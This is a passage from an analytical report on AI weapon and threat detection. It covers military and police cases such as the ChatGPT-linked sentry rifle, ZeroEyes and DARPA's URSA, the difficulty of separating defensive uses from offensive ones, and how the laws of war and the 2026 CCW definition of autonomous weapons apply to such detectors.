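The tool reportedly estimated a location and did not recognise commands or weapons. An approximate location can be useful for sending a drone to take a closer look, but using it to bomb a crowded neighbourhood is much more dangerous. Outsiders do not know the tool's margin of error, so they cannot tell how much it contributed to the civilian deaths. The choice of bombs and the number of civilian deaths that commanders were willing to accept may have mattered more.

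Human Rights Watch's *Gaza* (2024) examines four other Israeli digital tools and warns that they may increase the risk to civilians. One of them, Lavender, scores people for suspected membership of an armed group. This resembles a threat score, but it is based on surveillance data about a person rather than video of a weapon. In 2024, the Israeli military denied using AI to identify terrorist operatives and described its systems as tools for analysts.

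### The voice-controlled rifle

In January 2025, a video spread online of a motorised rifle that turned and fired when its builder, an engineer known as STS 3D, spoke to it. The engineer had connected the rifle to an OpenAI service that lets software hold spoken conversations with the company's models. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle* (2025), the engineer told ChatGPT that they were under attack from the front left and front right, and ordered it to respond. The rifle then fired what appeared to be blanks towards the walls.

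The model in the demonstration responded to spoken commands but apparently did not recognise a target. The engineer's order already included the directions, so the model only had to turn words into movements.

OpenAI cut off the engineer's access. In a statement quoted in Tangermann's *OpenAI Cuts Off Engineer Who Created ChatGPT-Powered Robotic Sentry Rifle*, the company said it had "proactively identified" the violation. It did not explain whether it had noticed suspicious requests or seen the video. If it was the video, a more discreet builder might have kept access for much longer.

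OpenAI cut off the engineer's access to ChatGPT, but this did not disable the motorised gun. *Viral ChatGPT-powered sentry gun gets shut down by OpenAI*, Kowatek's repost of an Ars Technica story, reports that the engineer had shown the gun in videos by November 2024, before the video that included ChatGPT. OpenAI had no control over the gun or over other speech software. It has also published Whisper, the speech recogniser that Singapore's air force adapted, and cannot revoke copies that people have already downloaded.

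A provider also sees only what passes through its service. An instruction to turn 30 degrees to the left could be meant for a camera, a stage light or a gun. Talk of being under attack is more suspicious, but it also occurs in games and films. The service also keeps improving for every customer. OpenAI's *Changelog* records a voice model released in July 2026 that handles noise better, which is useful both in a busy kitchen and on a firing range.

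OpenAI already had military contracts when it blocked the engineer, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks developer who linked ChatGPT to weapons system*. The block was therefore a decision about one customer's use, not a general refusal to work with armed forces.

### What a published model adds

People can already download free software that finds people and vehicles in video or turns speech into text. A published weapon detector saves its user the work of collecting and labelling pictures of weapons, and can run on a laptop. But *CCTV-Gun* showed that such detectors can perform badly on footage from unfamiliar cameras. How much a detector would help an attacker also depends on what else they have.

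Public models and data mainly save time and money for armies that have their own footage. CSIS found that Ukrainian engineers often start from open-source vision models, and that some companies train on public data from social media. They then need recent examples from the front. Pierson explains that an analyst may only need to know that an object is a tank, while targeting can require knowing which type of tank it is. Those labels go out of date as the enemy changes its equipment and camouflage. Even in the United States, secrecy rules often keep developers from getting the images they need. Access to a collection of battlefield footage like Ukraine's would therefore help a smaller army much more than another public set of gun photographs would.

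**Armed groups** have used shop-bought drones for years. Islamic State dropped grenades from them during the battle for Mosul in 2016 and 2017, and its operators chose targets by watching the video. There is little solid public evidence that such groups use recognition models to choose targets. A published model could reduce their need for skilled operators, but most groups would still lack a large set of labelled footage from their own cameras, safe places to test and people to keep the model up to date. They might get some of this from a friendly government or a captured drone. Ukrainian companies encrypt their software to protect it if a drone is captured, since an enemy can copy the hardware within weeks.

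These shortages offer less protection against a group that doesn't care whom it kills. An army that wants to avoid hitting civilians needs a model that can tell a soldier from a farmer, and a lot of evidence that it works. A group that wants to attack a crowd doesn't need to make that distinction. Free software can already find people, so restricting weapon detectors would do little to stop such an attack.

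**Private individuals** usually gain even less. Someone who plans to shoot people at close range can see them and doesn't need software to recognise them. Recognition matters more for a weapon left unattended, for instance to guard a house, but the most likely victims of such a weapon include neighbours and delivery drivers. Most people could not solve the mechanical problems that the builder of the voice-controlled rifle solved. Even a skilled builder could not make an unattended gun safe for visitors without a reliable way to judge intent.

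**Governments that watch borders or protests** often have the cameras, money and staff that other actors lack. They can also buy a finished product or borrow one from their armed forces. Maven has detected migrants crossing the southern US border and drug boats in the Caribbean, according to *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*. The US Coast Guard, which enforces the law at sea, also plans to adopt Maven Smart System (Harper, 2026, *Coast Guard's updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*). Recognition software can let a few officers monitor hundreds of cameras and search old footage for everyone who carried a particular object.

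Police could also use weapon labels as a pretext to break up a peaceful protest. Suppose 3,000 people in a crowd carry flagpoles, umbrellas or cameras, and nobody has a gun. A detector that mistakes one in a hundred of these objects for a weapon would label 30 people as armed. A commander who wanted to clear the square could cite those 30 alerts instead of having somebody check the pictures, as an honest commander would.

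Outsiders may struggle to find out which company supplied the software. Garcia and Katirai found that about 30% of the conference sponsors with military or surveillance ties did not publicly disclose those ties. Publishing a detector can help outsiders check it, because anyone can then test it on pictures of umbrellas and flagpoles to see whether it mistakes them for weapons. A police force can prevent such tests by keeping its own product private.

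## Can defensive uses be separated from offensive ones?

Lawmakers who want to allow a school's gun alarm but forbid a weapon that targets people carrying rifles need a way to distinguish them. They could go by the designer's purpose, the operator, what the model recognises, what its output triggers or where the system operates. Each criterion works in some cases but fails in others.

### The designer's purpose

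A designer's purpose influences what a model can find. VFRAME, a project led by the artist and researcher Adam Harvey, builds detectors that find cluster munitions in conflict videos, so that human-rights investigators don't have to watch all the footage. More than 100 countries have banned these weapons, and a model that finds their remains after an attack is much more useful to a prosecutor than to the people who fired them.

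Bajon, a researcher at the UN's disarmament research institute, also had a peaceful purpose. He suggests using small-arms recognition to sort seized weapons and check large shipments for import and export control. But he adds that national armies could use it to check their own stocks from photographs. This might help an army notice stolen rifles or prepare for war.

*A Call to Arms* (Abedin, Bais and colleagues, 2025) has a more mixed purpose. The researchers trained a YOLOv11 detector on pictures of military equipment and ran it on 7,060 images that a Twitter account about weapons in Ukraine had posted in 2022. They worked with the Small Arms Survey, a research group in Geneva, and hope that such tools will help aid agencies learn which armed group controls a road and whom to ask for access. The US Army Research Office funded the work. Abedin and colleagues warn that "malicious actors"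 could use similar methods to track weapons or anticipate military operations.

The second of these risks looks small so far. In the study, the share of images showing land mines tended to rise about four days before deaths did, but the tally of detected objects lists only eight such images for the whole period. A pattern based on so few images could easily be chance.

The detector's failure to recognise civilians is a more immediate concern. Its average precision was 0.892 for tanks and 0.915 for aircraft, but zero for civilians. The test pictures contained only one civilian, and the dataset that supplied most of the training pictures had 53 labelled civilians and more than 13,000 soldiers. This hardly matters to a researcher counting tanks, but someone who reused the model to choose targets would have a detector that had barely learned what a civilian looks like. The designers' peaceful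 purpose would not protect civilians from this use, and the gaps it left in the training data would make the use more dangerous.

### The operator

Restricting sales by type of customer is easier to enforce than a rule about the designer's intent. A seller can check, for example, that a customer is a school, which cannot order an air strike.

ZeroEyes, a gun-detection company founded by former US Navy SEALs, sells to both schools and armed forces. Schools are its main business, according to TechNewsWorld's *AI Gun Detection Firm ZeroEyes Awarded Air Force Drone Grant*. In August 2026, the company announced an installation in a Delaware school district, Police Magazine's *ZeroEyes, Advantech & Camden Police Partner to Bring AI Gun Detection Technology* (2026) reports. In March, ZeroEyes (2026) had announced a $1.19 million Pentagon contract for its government subsidiary to improve security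 at air bases. The subsidiary's brochure, ZeroEyes Government Solutions' *ZE Awareness Kit (ZEAK)* (2024), offers soldiers and police AI models that detect people, vehicles, firearms, ships, phones and small drones. It recommends the kit for security cameras and coastal monitoring, but also for "tactical environments".

Much of this military business is protective. Tyndall Air Force Base's *ZeroEyes technology helps detect potential firearms threats* (2024) shows an analyst demonstrating the software, which works with existing security cameras. This use is closer to school security than to drone targeting. A ban on sales to armed forces would deny the base this software but still let police use it against protesters.

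### What the model recognises

A model that finds only land mines cannot pick out a person to shoot. The NATO-funded research that Garcia and Katirai describe includes two such projects. In one, drones film trained honeybees, which gather around traces of explosive, and software locates the bees. In the other, researchers created artificial microwave images of buried mines because real images were scarce.

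A commercial product already comes close to the use that Garcia and Katirai fear, in which an army clears a path for its attack. Soldier Systems, a military equipment site, reports that Safe Pro and Red Cat are putting software that recognises more than 150 types of mines and other explosives on Red Cat's Black Widow drones. The drones will send what they find to the US Army's digital map during flight. This would help troops avoid mines when they advance, but also when they retreat or try to reach wounded civilians. So even a model that can't recognise people is hard to classify as defensive or offensive.

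Lawmakers could allow models that report facts, such as the presence of a rifle, and forbid those that judge people. When the defence analyst Paul Scharre advised URSA, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, he was comfortable with machines presenting facts but less so with machines making judgements, such as whether someone is a combatant.

URSA seems at first to be on the wrong side of that line. DARPA's *URSA* describes the goal as detecting "the subtle differences between hostile and innocent people" in cities before US troops meet them. The agency planned to combine drones and other sensors with research on human behaviour, and *Can battlefield drones spot threats to troops?* (Williams, 2019) names four contractors for the first phase. The system would also measure people's responses to "natural or created stimuli" to help work out their intent, according to Route Fifty's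 *Surveillance that spots suspicious behavior* (2018).

Defense One's *Here's the Key Innovation in DARPA AI Project* (2019) describes how a drone would approach an unknown person in the street and give a warning or an instruction, such as "turn north". It would watch what the person does, and might try several times. A human would then receive the video, the location and a record of the responses, and help decide what to do. The purpose of judging hostility was partly to protect bystanders. The programme's manager, Lieutenant Colonel Philip Root, wanted to keep civilians and soldiers from surprising each other, because such meetings can end in a shooting. He consulted ethicists before DARPA had hired any contractors.

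Not following a drone's warning is weak evidence of hostile intent, because the person may be deaf, not understand the language or be too frightened to move. Suppose that 1,000 innocent people and ten attackers approach a patrol. If all the attackers and 5% of the innocent people don't follow the warning, 50 of those 60 people are innocent. Repeating the warning helps people who missed it the first time, but it doesn't help people who are deaf.

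Scharre's distinction also becomes hard to apply. "Did not turn north after three warnings" is a fact, but a nervous soldier may read it as a judgement. Root planned to give humans more control as suspicion increased. That is sensible, but by then the soldier would be looking at somebody the system had already singled out.

### What the output triggers

The US Defense Department defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. The philosopher Thomas Simpson, in *AlphaGo's Move 37 and Its Implications for AI-Supported Military Decision-Making*, gives the example of a drone that recognises enemy fighters by their uniforms and may shoot them with no human involved. Image recognition alone would not meet the definition, which concerns what the whole system does.

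An army base with a rifle detector on its gate camera could connect the detector to a guard's screen or to a remotely controlled weapon.

| | Alert to a guard | Location to a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained weights** | The same file | The same file |
| **Output** | A picture with a box round the object | A position that updates many times a second |
| **Acceptable delay** | Several seconds | A fraction of a second |
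| **Link to a weapon** | None, though the guard may carry one | A connection to the weapon's controls |
| **Human role** | Looks, asks questions and chooses a response | Approves each shot, or only switches the system on |
| **If the rifle is an umbrella** | A guard walks to the gate for nothing | Somebody may die |

During the four-second delay, someone walking at 1.4 metres a second moves 5.6 metres. A guard can still find them, but a weapon aimed at their old position could hit someone else. The second arrangement therefore needs tracking software as well as a detector.

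The trained weights, the numbers that the model learned from its training pictures, are identical in both arrangements. The army might retrain the model on pictures from its own cameras, since detectors often do badly on unfamiliar footage, but the retrained weights would also work in both. Banning the connection to the weapon would stop the weapon and leave the guard's alarm working, whereas banning the weights would stop both. The output is therefore the most useful of the five distinctions for deciding what people may do with a detector.

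It still fails to catch some dangerous uses. The alert at Kenwood High School had no link to a weapon, but according to the students' lawsuit it brought police officers with their guns drawn. On a battlefield, a warning can reach many armed people at once. Janes' *US Army Boomerang shot detection system integrated into mobile networks* describes a gunshot detector that soldiers wear. Its maker, Raytheon, connected it to the Android version of the Army's digital map so that command posts can pinpoint enemy fire in real time. Marking a position on the map does not fire a weapon, but a mortar crew can use the mark to aim, just as a patrol can use it to decide where to take cover.

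ZeroEyes has connected its detector to the same family of map software. SOFWERX's *CPO 81 Tech Tuesday ZeroEyes, Inc*, a summary from an organisation that introduces companies to US special forces, lists text messages, phone apps and military command systems as other ways to deliver the alerts. A school principal and a military commander can receive similar information from similar software, but they differ in what they can order in response.

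#### A robot with a siren

An Air Force project doesn't fit neatly into either column of the table. ZeroEyes (2022) announced a $750,000 contract to connect its gun detector to robots and drones at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota. When the software identified a gun, it would send the location to a robot or drone, which would try to delay and disorient the attacker with strobe lights and high-pitched sirens until security staff arrived. Fox News reported that a person would verify the threat before releasing the robot or drone. According to the contract's abstract, reproduced in InKnowVation's *ZeroEyes AI-enabled Drones/Robots for Active Shooter Deterrence (DRASD)*, the system would also keep tracking the target automatically.

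These plans include most of what a weapon would need from a detector: a location, continuous tracking and a machine that responds. The equipment was non-lethal, and delaying a gunman with a siren could save lives. But someone could replace the siren with a gun without changing the detector. ZeroEyes' chief technology officer also spoke of an "exciting possibility" of extending the system to schools, so a response developed for an air base could later be used there.

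The human check may be brief. In the TechNewsWorld interview, ZeroEyes' co-founder Sam Alaimo said that the company's reviewers "have the final say on what's a gun". He said the software finds the object, a reviewer checks it and the client gets the alert within three to five seconds. That may be long enough to recognise a rifle in a clear picture, but at Kenwood the district's staff took up to two minutes to reject the alert about the bag of crisps. A law that required only human approval would allow a two-second glance as well as a two-minute check.

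### Where the system operates

A camera fixed to a wall covers only the area in front of it, so it can alert a guard to someone at the gate but cannot follow that person home. Its location is also easy to check, since a visitor can see where it is.

Weapon detection is now moving from wall-mounted cameras to drones. ZeroEyes sells a kit that lets police and other public safety agencies search live drone video for firearms, people, vehicles and ships. Alaimo described almost the same ability for civilian and military use. He told TechNewsWorld that sports arenas wanted a drone that could follow a gunman around the stands, and that a drone able to find an armed person in a crowd would be "a major asset" at an undermanned base in a combat zone.

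Systems in civilian settings may also do more than raise an alarm. *Drones are the latest buzzy tech aimed at stopping a school shooting* (Von Quednow, 2026) describes remotely launched drones that can break through windows and help clear classrooms. Their purpose is defensive, but a rule that treated every system inside a school as a harmless alarm would misclassify them.

### When a rival cannot tell the difference

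War can become more likely when countries struggle to tell defence from attack. The political scientist Robert Jervis explained why in a 1978 essay on the security dilemma, the problem that the steps one state takes to protect itself often make others less safe. He argued that the dilemma's severity depends on whether attacking is easier than defending and whether defensive weapons look different from offensive ones.

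If offensive and defensive weapons look different, Jervis expected three benefits. Peaceful states can recognise one another by what they buy, they get a warning when a neighbour starts buying weapons for an attack, and they can agree to ban those weapons without giving up their own protection. States lose much of this if the weapons look alike, and the situation is most dangerous if attacking is also easier than defending. Jervis thought Europe before the First World War came close to this worst case. He believed the technology of the time favoured defence, but leaders thought the opposite and acted accordingly.

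Rifle detectors do not fit neatly into Jervis's distinction between offensive and defensive weapons. A neighbouring state that obtained a copy of the software could not tell from it whether the owner meant to guard a border or cross it, but it could learn something from the equipment used with the software. Jervis regarded fortifications and warning systems as mostly defensive because they cannot take another state's territory. A thousand detectors on fixed towers would count as a warning system, but the same detectors on armed drones would not.

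Diplomats had a similar argument between the world wars. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga held that whether a weapon is offensive depends on which end you are looking at. Britain's foreign secretary, Sir John Simon, replied that there were clear cases on either side, even without a fine line between them. Simon's answer works fairly well for complete systems, such as a camera with a siren or a drone with a warhead, but badly for the software inside them.

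Software also weakens the early warning that Jervis hoped for. He assumed that a state would almost always need a fairly long time to build an attacking force, and that others would notice. An army that already owns thousands of drones could install a new detector on them overnight, and its neighbours might not notice. The neighbours would then have to judge the drones by the worst they could do with any software.

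This doesn't mean that recognition software makes war likely. Jervis thought states could still be secure when offensive and defensive weapons looked alike, if defending was easier than attacking. He thought this had been the case for most of history. Cheap drones that spot riflemen may help defenders as much as attackers. The argument also concerns states that fear each other's armies, so it hardly applies to a school or a police force.

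### Should researchers refuse military work?

Researchers who cannot control how people use a model may try to control whom they work with. Garcia and Katirai's study shows how difficult that would be in computer vision. Garcia and Katirai collected the names of sponsors from 36 meetings of the field's main conferences, CVPR, ICCV and ECCV. After removing duplicates, universities, publishers and others, they had 469 companies and research institutes. They looked for military or surveillance uses on each one's website, then on the wider web, and finally checked six public databases of arms and surveillance companies.

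Garcia and Katirai found military ties for 136 sponsors (29%) and surveillance ties for another 70 (15%), together 44%. They counted sponsors with both kinds as military. Companies whose main business is military or surveillance work, such as Lockheed Martin and Anduril, are a small part of the total. Most of the others either mention such work on their websites alongside other products or, in roughly 60 cases (about 30% of those with ties), don't mention it at all. For this last group, the method shows only that the evidence came from somewhere other than the company's website, though Garcia and Katirai sometimes describe these organisations as hiding the connection.

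About half of the American sponsors had military or surveillance ties, compared with about 41% of the Chinese ones. The American ties were mostly military, while the Chinese ties were mostly to surveillance. Companies that collect and label data were especially likely to have ties, at 79%, though some industry categories contain only a few sponsors. This matters for weapon recognition because staff who label rifles for one customer know how to label them for another.

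The 44% is a share of sponsors, so it does not measure how much research or money serves military ends. The study did not record the size of each company. One author did most of the classification, and the other reviewed the surveillance cases. Both relied mainly on sources in English. They may have missed secret contracts and ties documented only in other languages.

One of their case studies suggests that even fairness research can be dual-use. In 2020, an ECCV workshop held a contest with 151 participants to reduce gender and skin-colour bias in face recognition. AnyVision, an Israeli surveillance company, funded the €1,000 and €500 prizes and helped label the images. Garcia and Katirai point out that the company's systems operate in the occupied Palestinian territories, where recognising darker faces more accurately would make surveillance more effective. They do not show that any entry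 was used in a product. Gun detectors could raise the same problem, because training a model not to mistake phones in dark-skinned hands for guns protects students like those at Kenwood but also improves the model for any army fighting in Africa.

By contrast, Meerveld, Lindelauf and colleagues (2023) at the Netherlands Defence Academy and Tilburg University argue in *The irresponsibility of not using AI in the military* that the debate has concentrated too much on autonomous weapons. Most military decisions come long before anyone fires. Staff study the terrain, compare plans, analyse satellite pictures and estimate the harm to civilians, often by hand and under time pressure. Tired people in a hurry stick to their first impression or agree with the group. Meerveld and colleagues conclude that if AI can reduce such mistakes, ignoring it would be "irresponsible and unethical", because soldiers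 and civilians would face greater risks.

They want humans to stay in control and accept that AI has biases of its own. Their argument is strongest where the software adds a check that people would otherwise skip. The outdated intelligence behind the Minab school strike is a plausible example. But they give examples of what AI could do and few measurements of whether people who use it make fewer mistakes. Bad advice can make decisions worse, as it did in the simulated drone experiment by Holbrook and colleagues. An army could also use the time AI saves to attack more targets instead of checking each one more carefully.

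Elke Schwarz, a political theorist, made a broader objection, telling Computer Weekly that war is a "socio-political problem" that technology cannot solve, and that more technology does "quite the contrary". This is a good reason to doubt that better recognition will make wars rarer or shorter, but it leaves open whether better recognition could prevent an attack on a particular school in a war already under way.

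A researcher could accept much of both arguments and agree to help an army find civilians near a target, but refuse to connect a detector to a weapon. But once the army had the trained weights, its own engineers could make that connection.

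## What do the laws of war require before such an alert leads to an attack?

International humanitarian law, which governs the conduct of war, regulates weapons and attacks regardless of what a detector was designed for. Most of the relevant rules apply when someone plans to fire based on an alert, but one applies earlier, when a state develops or buys a new weapon.

The laws of war apply only in armed conflict. If the man with the long dark object appears at the gate of a base in a country at peace, human-rights law and national law apply instead, and the guards may generally kill him only to stop an imminent threat to life. In a war, soldiers may kill an enemy fighter who isn't threatening anyone at the time. A mistaken label is therefore more dangerous in a war, because the soldiers don't have to wait for the man to do anything.

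### From alert to attack

The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The last column of the table covers the case where a detector has correctly labelled a rifle.

| Article | What attackers must do | What the label contributes |
|---|---|---|
| 48 | Distinguish civilians from combatants | Some evidence, since combatants usually carry weapons |
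| 50 | Treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt | It may reduce the doubt but rarely removes it |
| 51 | Spare civilians unless, and only for as long as, they take a direct part in hostilities; avoid civilian harm that would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage | Little about what the person is doing, and nothing about who is nearby |
| 57 | Do everything feasible to verify the target, and cancel the attack if the target turns out to be unlawful | A reason to look more closely |
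| 41 | Spare anyone who clearly shows an intention to surrender, or whose wounds leave them defenceless, as long as they commit no hostile act and do not try to escape | Nothing, since a person who is surrendering may still have a rifle |

Which precautions are feasible under article 57 depends on the circumstances. Soldiers under fire may have one second to look at a man in a doorway, while a crew whose drone can circle for twenty minutes can follow him, change the camera angle and ask troops on the ground what they know. Software can also make more precautions feasible. If an army has a model that reliably detects children near a target and runs in two seconds, a commander would struggle to justify leaving it off.

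Armed forces can fulfil their duty to cancel an attack only if they have a working line of communication. At Kenwood High School, staff rejected the alert within two minutes, but the principal missed their message. An army with the same fault in its system could fire at someone its analysts had already identified as a farmer.

Article 50 sets no numerical threshold for doubt. When Britain ratified the protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only if substantial doubt remains after the attacker has assessed the available information. In its 2003 judgment against the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably have believed that the target was a combatant. A confidence score of 0.82 for "rifle" doesn't show whether that belief would be reasonable, because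 the score concerns only the object.

### Which states the rules bind

More than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia, Ukraine and Britain, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India, Pakistan and Turkey have not. Most of these rules still bind them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The protocol mainly covers wars between states, so many of the rules that apply in civil wars also come from customary law.

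The United States accepts that it must distinguish civilians from combatants, take precautions and spare people who surrender. It was slower to accept the presumption of civilian status. The Defense Department's law of war manual rejected the presumption as a rule of customary international law in 2015, but under a July 2023 revision, commanders are to presume that people are protected from attack unless the available information indicates otherwise.

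Article 36 requires a state to determine, before it adopts a new weapon, whether international law would forbid its use. It is doubtful that this rule is customary law, although the United States has required such reviews as a matter of policy since 1974. According to an automatic United Nations transcript of the September 2026 talks on autonomous weapons, Turkey stated for the record that each state should carry out reviews according to its own obligations, and that joining the consensus did not mean accepting the text as settled customary law.

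The rules on doubt and on weapons reviews are thus the least firmly established outside the treaty. They also matter most for recognition software, because its output is always uncertain and testing could often find its faults in advance.

### Why a visible rifle is not enough

In 2009, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes and helps to interpret the laws of war, published guidance on direct participation in hostilities. It sets three conditions, all of which a civilian's act must meet before the civilian loses protection:

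1. The act is likely to harm a party's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects.
2. The act, or a coordinated operation of which it is an integral part, causes that harm directly, in a single step.
3. The purpose of the act is to support one party to the conflict by harming another.

Holding a rifle meets none of these conditions by itself. But under the guidance, members of an organised armed group whose continuing role is to fight remain lawful targets between battles, whether or not they are holding a weapon.

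Suppose a shopkeeper in a town where soldiers and rebels are fighting stands in his doorway at night with a rifle because looters have emptied the shops on either side. A drone's detector correctly labels the rifle with a confidence of 0.93. If 600 civilians in the town keep rifles, 50 rebels carry them, and the drone is equally likely to see any of these people, only about 8% of its correct rifle labels concern rebels. The operator would need other evidence before firing, such as that the man had just left a rebel position.

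Even a shot from the rifle would not show whether the shopkeeper may lawfully be attacked, because a camera would record much the same movement whether he was defending himself or helping the rebels. If he fires at a soldier who is robbing him, the guidance treats this as self-defence against unlawful violence, which does not meet the third condition. If he fires at a passing patrol to help the rebels, he meets all three conditions and the patrol may shoot back. He regains his protection when he has put the rifle away and gone home, unless he has in effect joined the rebels.

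The guidance is not binding, and several military lawyers rejected parts of it. Some of the experts the ICRC consulted asked it to remove their names. Kenneth Watkin, a former head of the Canadian forces' legal branch, objected that the guidance makes an army's cook a lawful target but not a rebel group's cook. Bill Boothby, a former British air force lawyer, criticised the "revolving door" that would let a civilian attack by night and regain protection each morning. The American scholar Michael Schmitt thought the causation test was too narrow. He had argued earlier that attackers should treat unclear cases as participation, partly to give civilians a reason to stay away from the fighting.

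Schmitt's earlier view would make more armed civilians lawful targets, and is hard to reconcile with a presumption of civilian status. Watkin's objection, by contrast, makes a weapon label less useful. If membership of a group is enough, an unarmed member is a lawful target and an armed outsider is not, so the operator needs evidence of membership more than evidence of a rifle. None of these critics argued that carrying a weapon is enough to make someone a lawful target.

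### What an overheard order proves

Commanding an attack counts as taking part in it under the ICRC's guidance, even if the commander is unarmed. A genuine order to fire on enemy troops is therefore stronger evidence that the speaker is taking part than carrying a rifle is. But it is hard to show that the sound was such an order and that the person in the video gave it.

Suppose a microphone picks up "Fire!" near a group of six men. Even if the word was an order and one of the six gave it, the recording alone doesn't identify him, and killing a man because his mouth was open would mean guessing that he was the speaker. An order can also be a reason not to attack, since a commander who shouts "cease fire" or tells his men to put down their rifles may be about to surrender.

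A longer intercept can prove much more. If a voice on a rebel frequency tells a gun crew to hit a bridge when the convoy reaches it, and shells land there two minutes later, the speaker's role is fairly clear. The attacker must still locate the speaker, and the transmitter may be in a house with other people in it. A relay operator who repeats an order may also be taking part in hostilities, because passing targeting information to troops usually meets the guidance's conditions, but the attacker might mistake the operator for the commander.

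Accent, one of the inputs to Meng's threat score, cannot fill these gaps. An attacker who relied on it would reverse the presumption in article 50.

### A fighter raises his hands

Now suppose the operator is right and the man is a rebel fighter, with a rifle on a sling. When he notices the drone, he stops and raises both hands. Under article 41, attacking him becomes unlawful as soon as his intention to surrender is clear, provided he doesn't fight or flee.

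If a man with a rifle raised his hands to surrender, a weapon detector would still draw a box round the rifle, perhaps with higher confidence than before, because his arms would no longer cover it. The clips by Ruiz-Santaquiteria and colleagues have no label for surrender, though developers could add one. Raised hands are easy to stage and film, but it would be harder to collect examples of all the other ways people surrender, such as waving a shirt, kneeling, walking slowly towards the enemy or throwing a rifle away.

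People have surrendered to aircraft. Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island surrendered to an unarmed American drone in 1991, and Russian soldiers have surrendered to Ukrainian drones that guided them to captivity. But such surrenders can fail even with people in control. According to a US military log that WikiLeaks published in 2010, a helicopter crew in Iraq reported in February 2007 that two men wanted to surrender. A military lawyer advised that they could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew later killed both. Article 41 contains no exception for aircraft, although the crew had no obvious way to take the men prisoner.

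In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (2015), the philosopher Robert Sparrow argues that surrender is an act of communication, and that an autonomous weapon can recognise it only by working out what a person intends in a particular setting. The same gesture can be a sincere surrender, a trick or a wave to a friend. His objection applies to weapons that operate for long periods without human supervision, during which many people might try to surrender. It doesn't cover every weapon. A shell in flight isn't expected to recognise surrender, because the target has almost no time to surrender between firing and impact. The objection would therefore apply strongly to a loitering munition that spends half an hour looking for riflemen, and hardly at all to one that dives at a man whom an operator selected three seconds earlier.

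The roboticist Ronald Arkin gives the best-known reply in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems* (2010). Arkin argues that a robot does not need to shoot first to protect itself, feels no fear or anger, and can combine evidence from many sensors faster than a soldier can. He also cites a US Army survey in Iraq, in which fewer than half of the soldiers and marines agreed that they should treat non-combatants with dignity and respect. If a machine made fewer unlawful attacks than such troops, insisting on human judgement would lead to more deaths.

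This is a serious argument, but it depends on a comparison that nobody has published for real combat, and a total error count can obscure who is harmed. Suppose a patrol meets 100 armed civilians and five surrendering fighters over a year. Soldiers wrongly shoot ten of the civilians and one of the surrendering fighters, or 11 people. A machine wrongly shoots only three civilians, but it cannot recognise surrender, so it also kills all five fighters, for a total of eight. Nobody can surrender to this machine, and once enemy fighters learn this, they have no reason to stop fighting.

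A combined system could avoid some of these problems if a model detected raised hands, paused the attack and sent the picture to a person, since pausing for a false surrender usually does less harm than ignoring a real one. This would not help if the enemy jammed the link to the operator, and such jamming is one of the main reasons armies want autonomy.

### A camera in Baghdad

On 12 July 2007, two American helicopters fired on a group of men in eastern Baghdad. They killed about a dozen people, including the Reuters photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen and his colleague Saeed Chmagh. Noor-Eldeen had crouched at the corner of a building and pointed a long lens towards American vehicles. The crew mistook the camera for a rocket-propelled grenade launcher. WikiLeaks published the gun-camera video in 2010.

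By then the army had investigated and concluded that the crews had acted lawfully. Troops on the ground reported finding weapons at the scene, including a grenade launcher, and the journalists wore nothing that marked them as press. American soldiers were fighting nearby. Not every mistake is a crime under the laws of war, and on these facts the crew's belief that the group was hostile may have been reasonable, even though it was wrong about Noor-Eldeen.

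The second attack is harder to defend. Minutes later a van stopped, and men without visible weapons began lifting the badly wounded Chmagh into it. The crew reported that the men were collecting bodies and weapons, received permission to fire and destroyed the van, killing Chmagh and wounding two children inside. Chmagh could no longer defend himself. One of the crew had earlier urged him, over the intercom, to pick up a weapon, so the crew evidently understood that it mattered whether he was armed. Nothing in the video shows the rescuers taking a direct part in hostilities, and they should have had the benefit of any doubt.

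No recognition model took part, so the case is evidence about human judgement. A detector with a "camera" class, trained on pictures from that height, might have given the crew a reason to look again, but one trained only on weapons could have reinforced the mistake by labelling the camera a weapon and giving a confidence score. Even a correct label for each object would have solved only part of the problem. If one man in the group carried a launcher, it did not follow that the man beside him was a fighter, and nobody could tell from object labels what the people with the van were doing.

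### The definition of an autonomous weapon

States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. On 4 September 2026, its expert group adopted a working definition by consensus. The legal scholar Aurel Sari analyses it in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The definition covers "a combination of one or more weapons and technological components operating together" that can identify, select and engage a target in a way that results in loss of life, without intervention by its operator.

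According to the United Nations transcript, the group's Dutch chair read out how delegations should understand these words before the group adopted the report. Systems are to be judged by their capability. States had considered and rejected proposals to judge them by the purpose of their design or their primary function. The chair also distinguished a specific group of targets, such as a formation that the attacking personnel have picked out themselves, from a category within which the machine chooses. Applied to a rifle detector, this reading gives roughly the following results.

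| Arrangement | Autonomous weapon? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The detector alerts a guard or an analyst | No | The person decides whether to attack |
| The detector aims a gun, which cannot fire until a soldier approves the shot | No | A human intervenes before each engagement |
| The same gun has an automatic mode that the army leaves switched off | Probably yes | It is still capable of firing alone |
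| An operator picks out one squad, and a drone tracks and attacks it | Probably not | People determined the specific group |
| An operator sends a drone to attack anyone with a rifle in a given area | Yes | The machine chooses within a category |

The last two rows correspond to the two possible accounts of how Ukraine uses its Hornet drones.

A model that only recognises weapons or commands falls outside the definition, which requires a system to be able to identify, select and engage targets. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair had put "identify" back into an earlier draft beside "select and engage", which brought the detector's function into the text.

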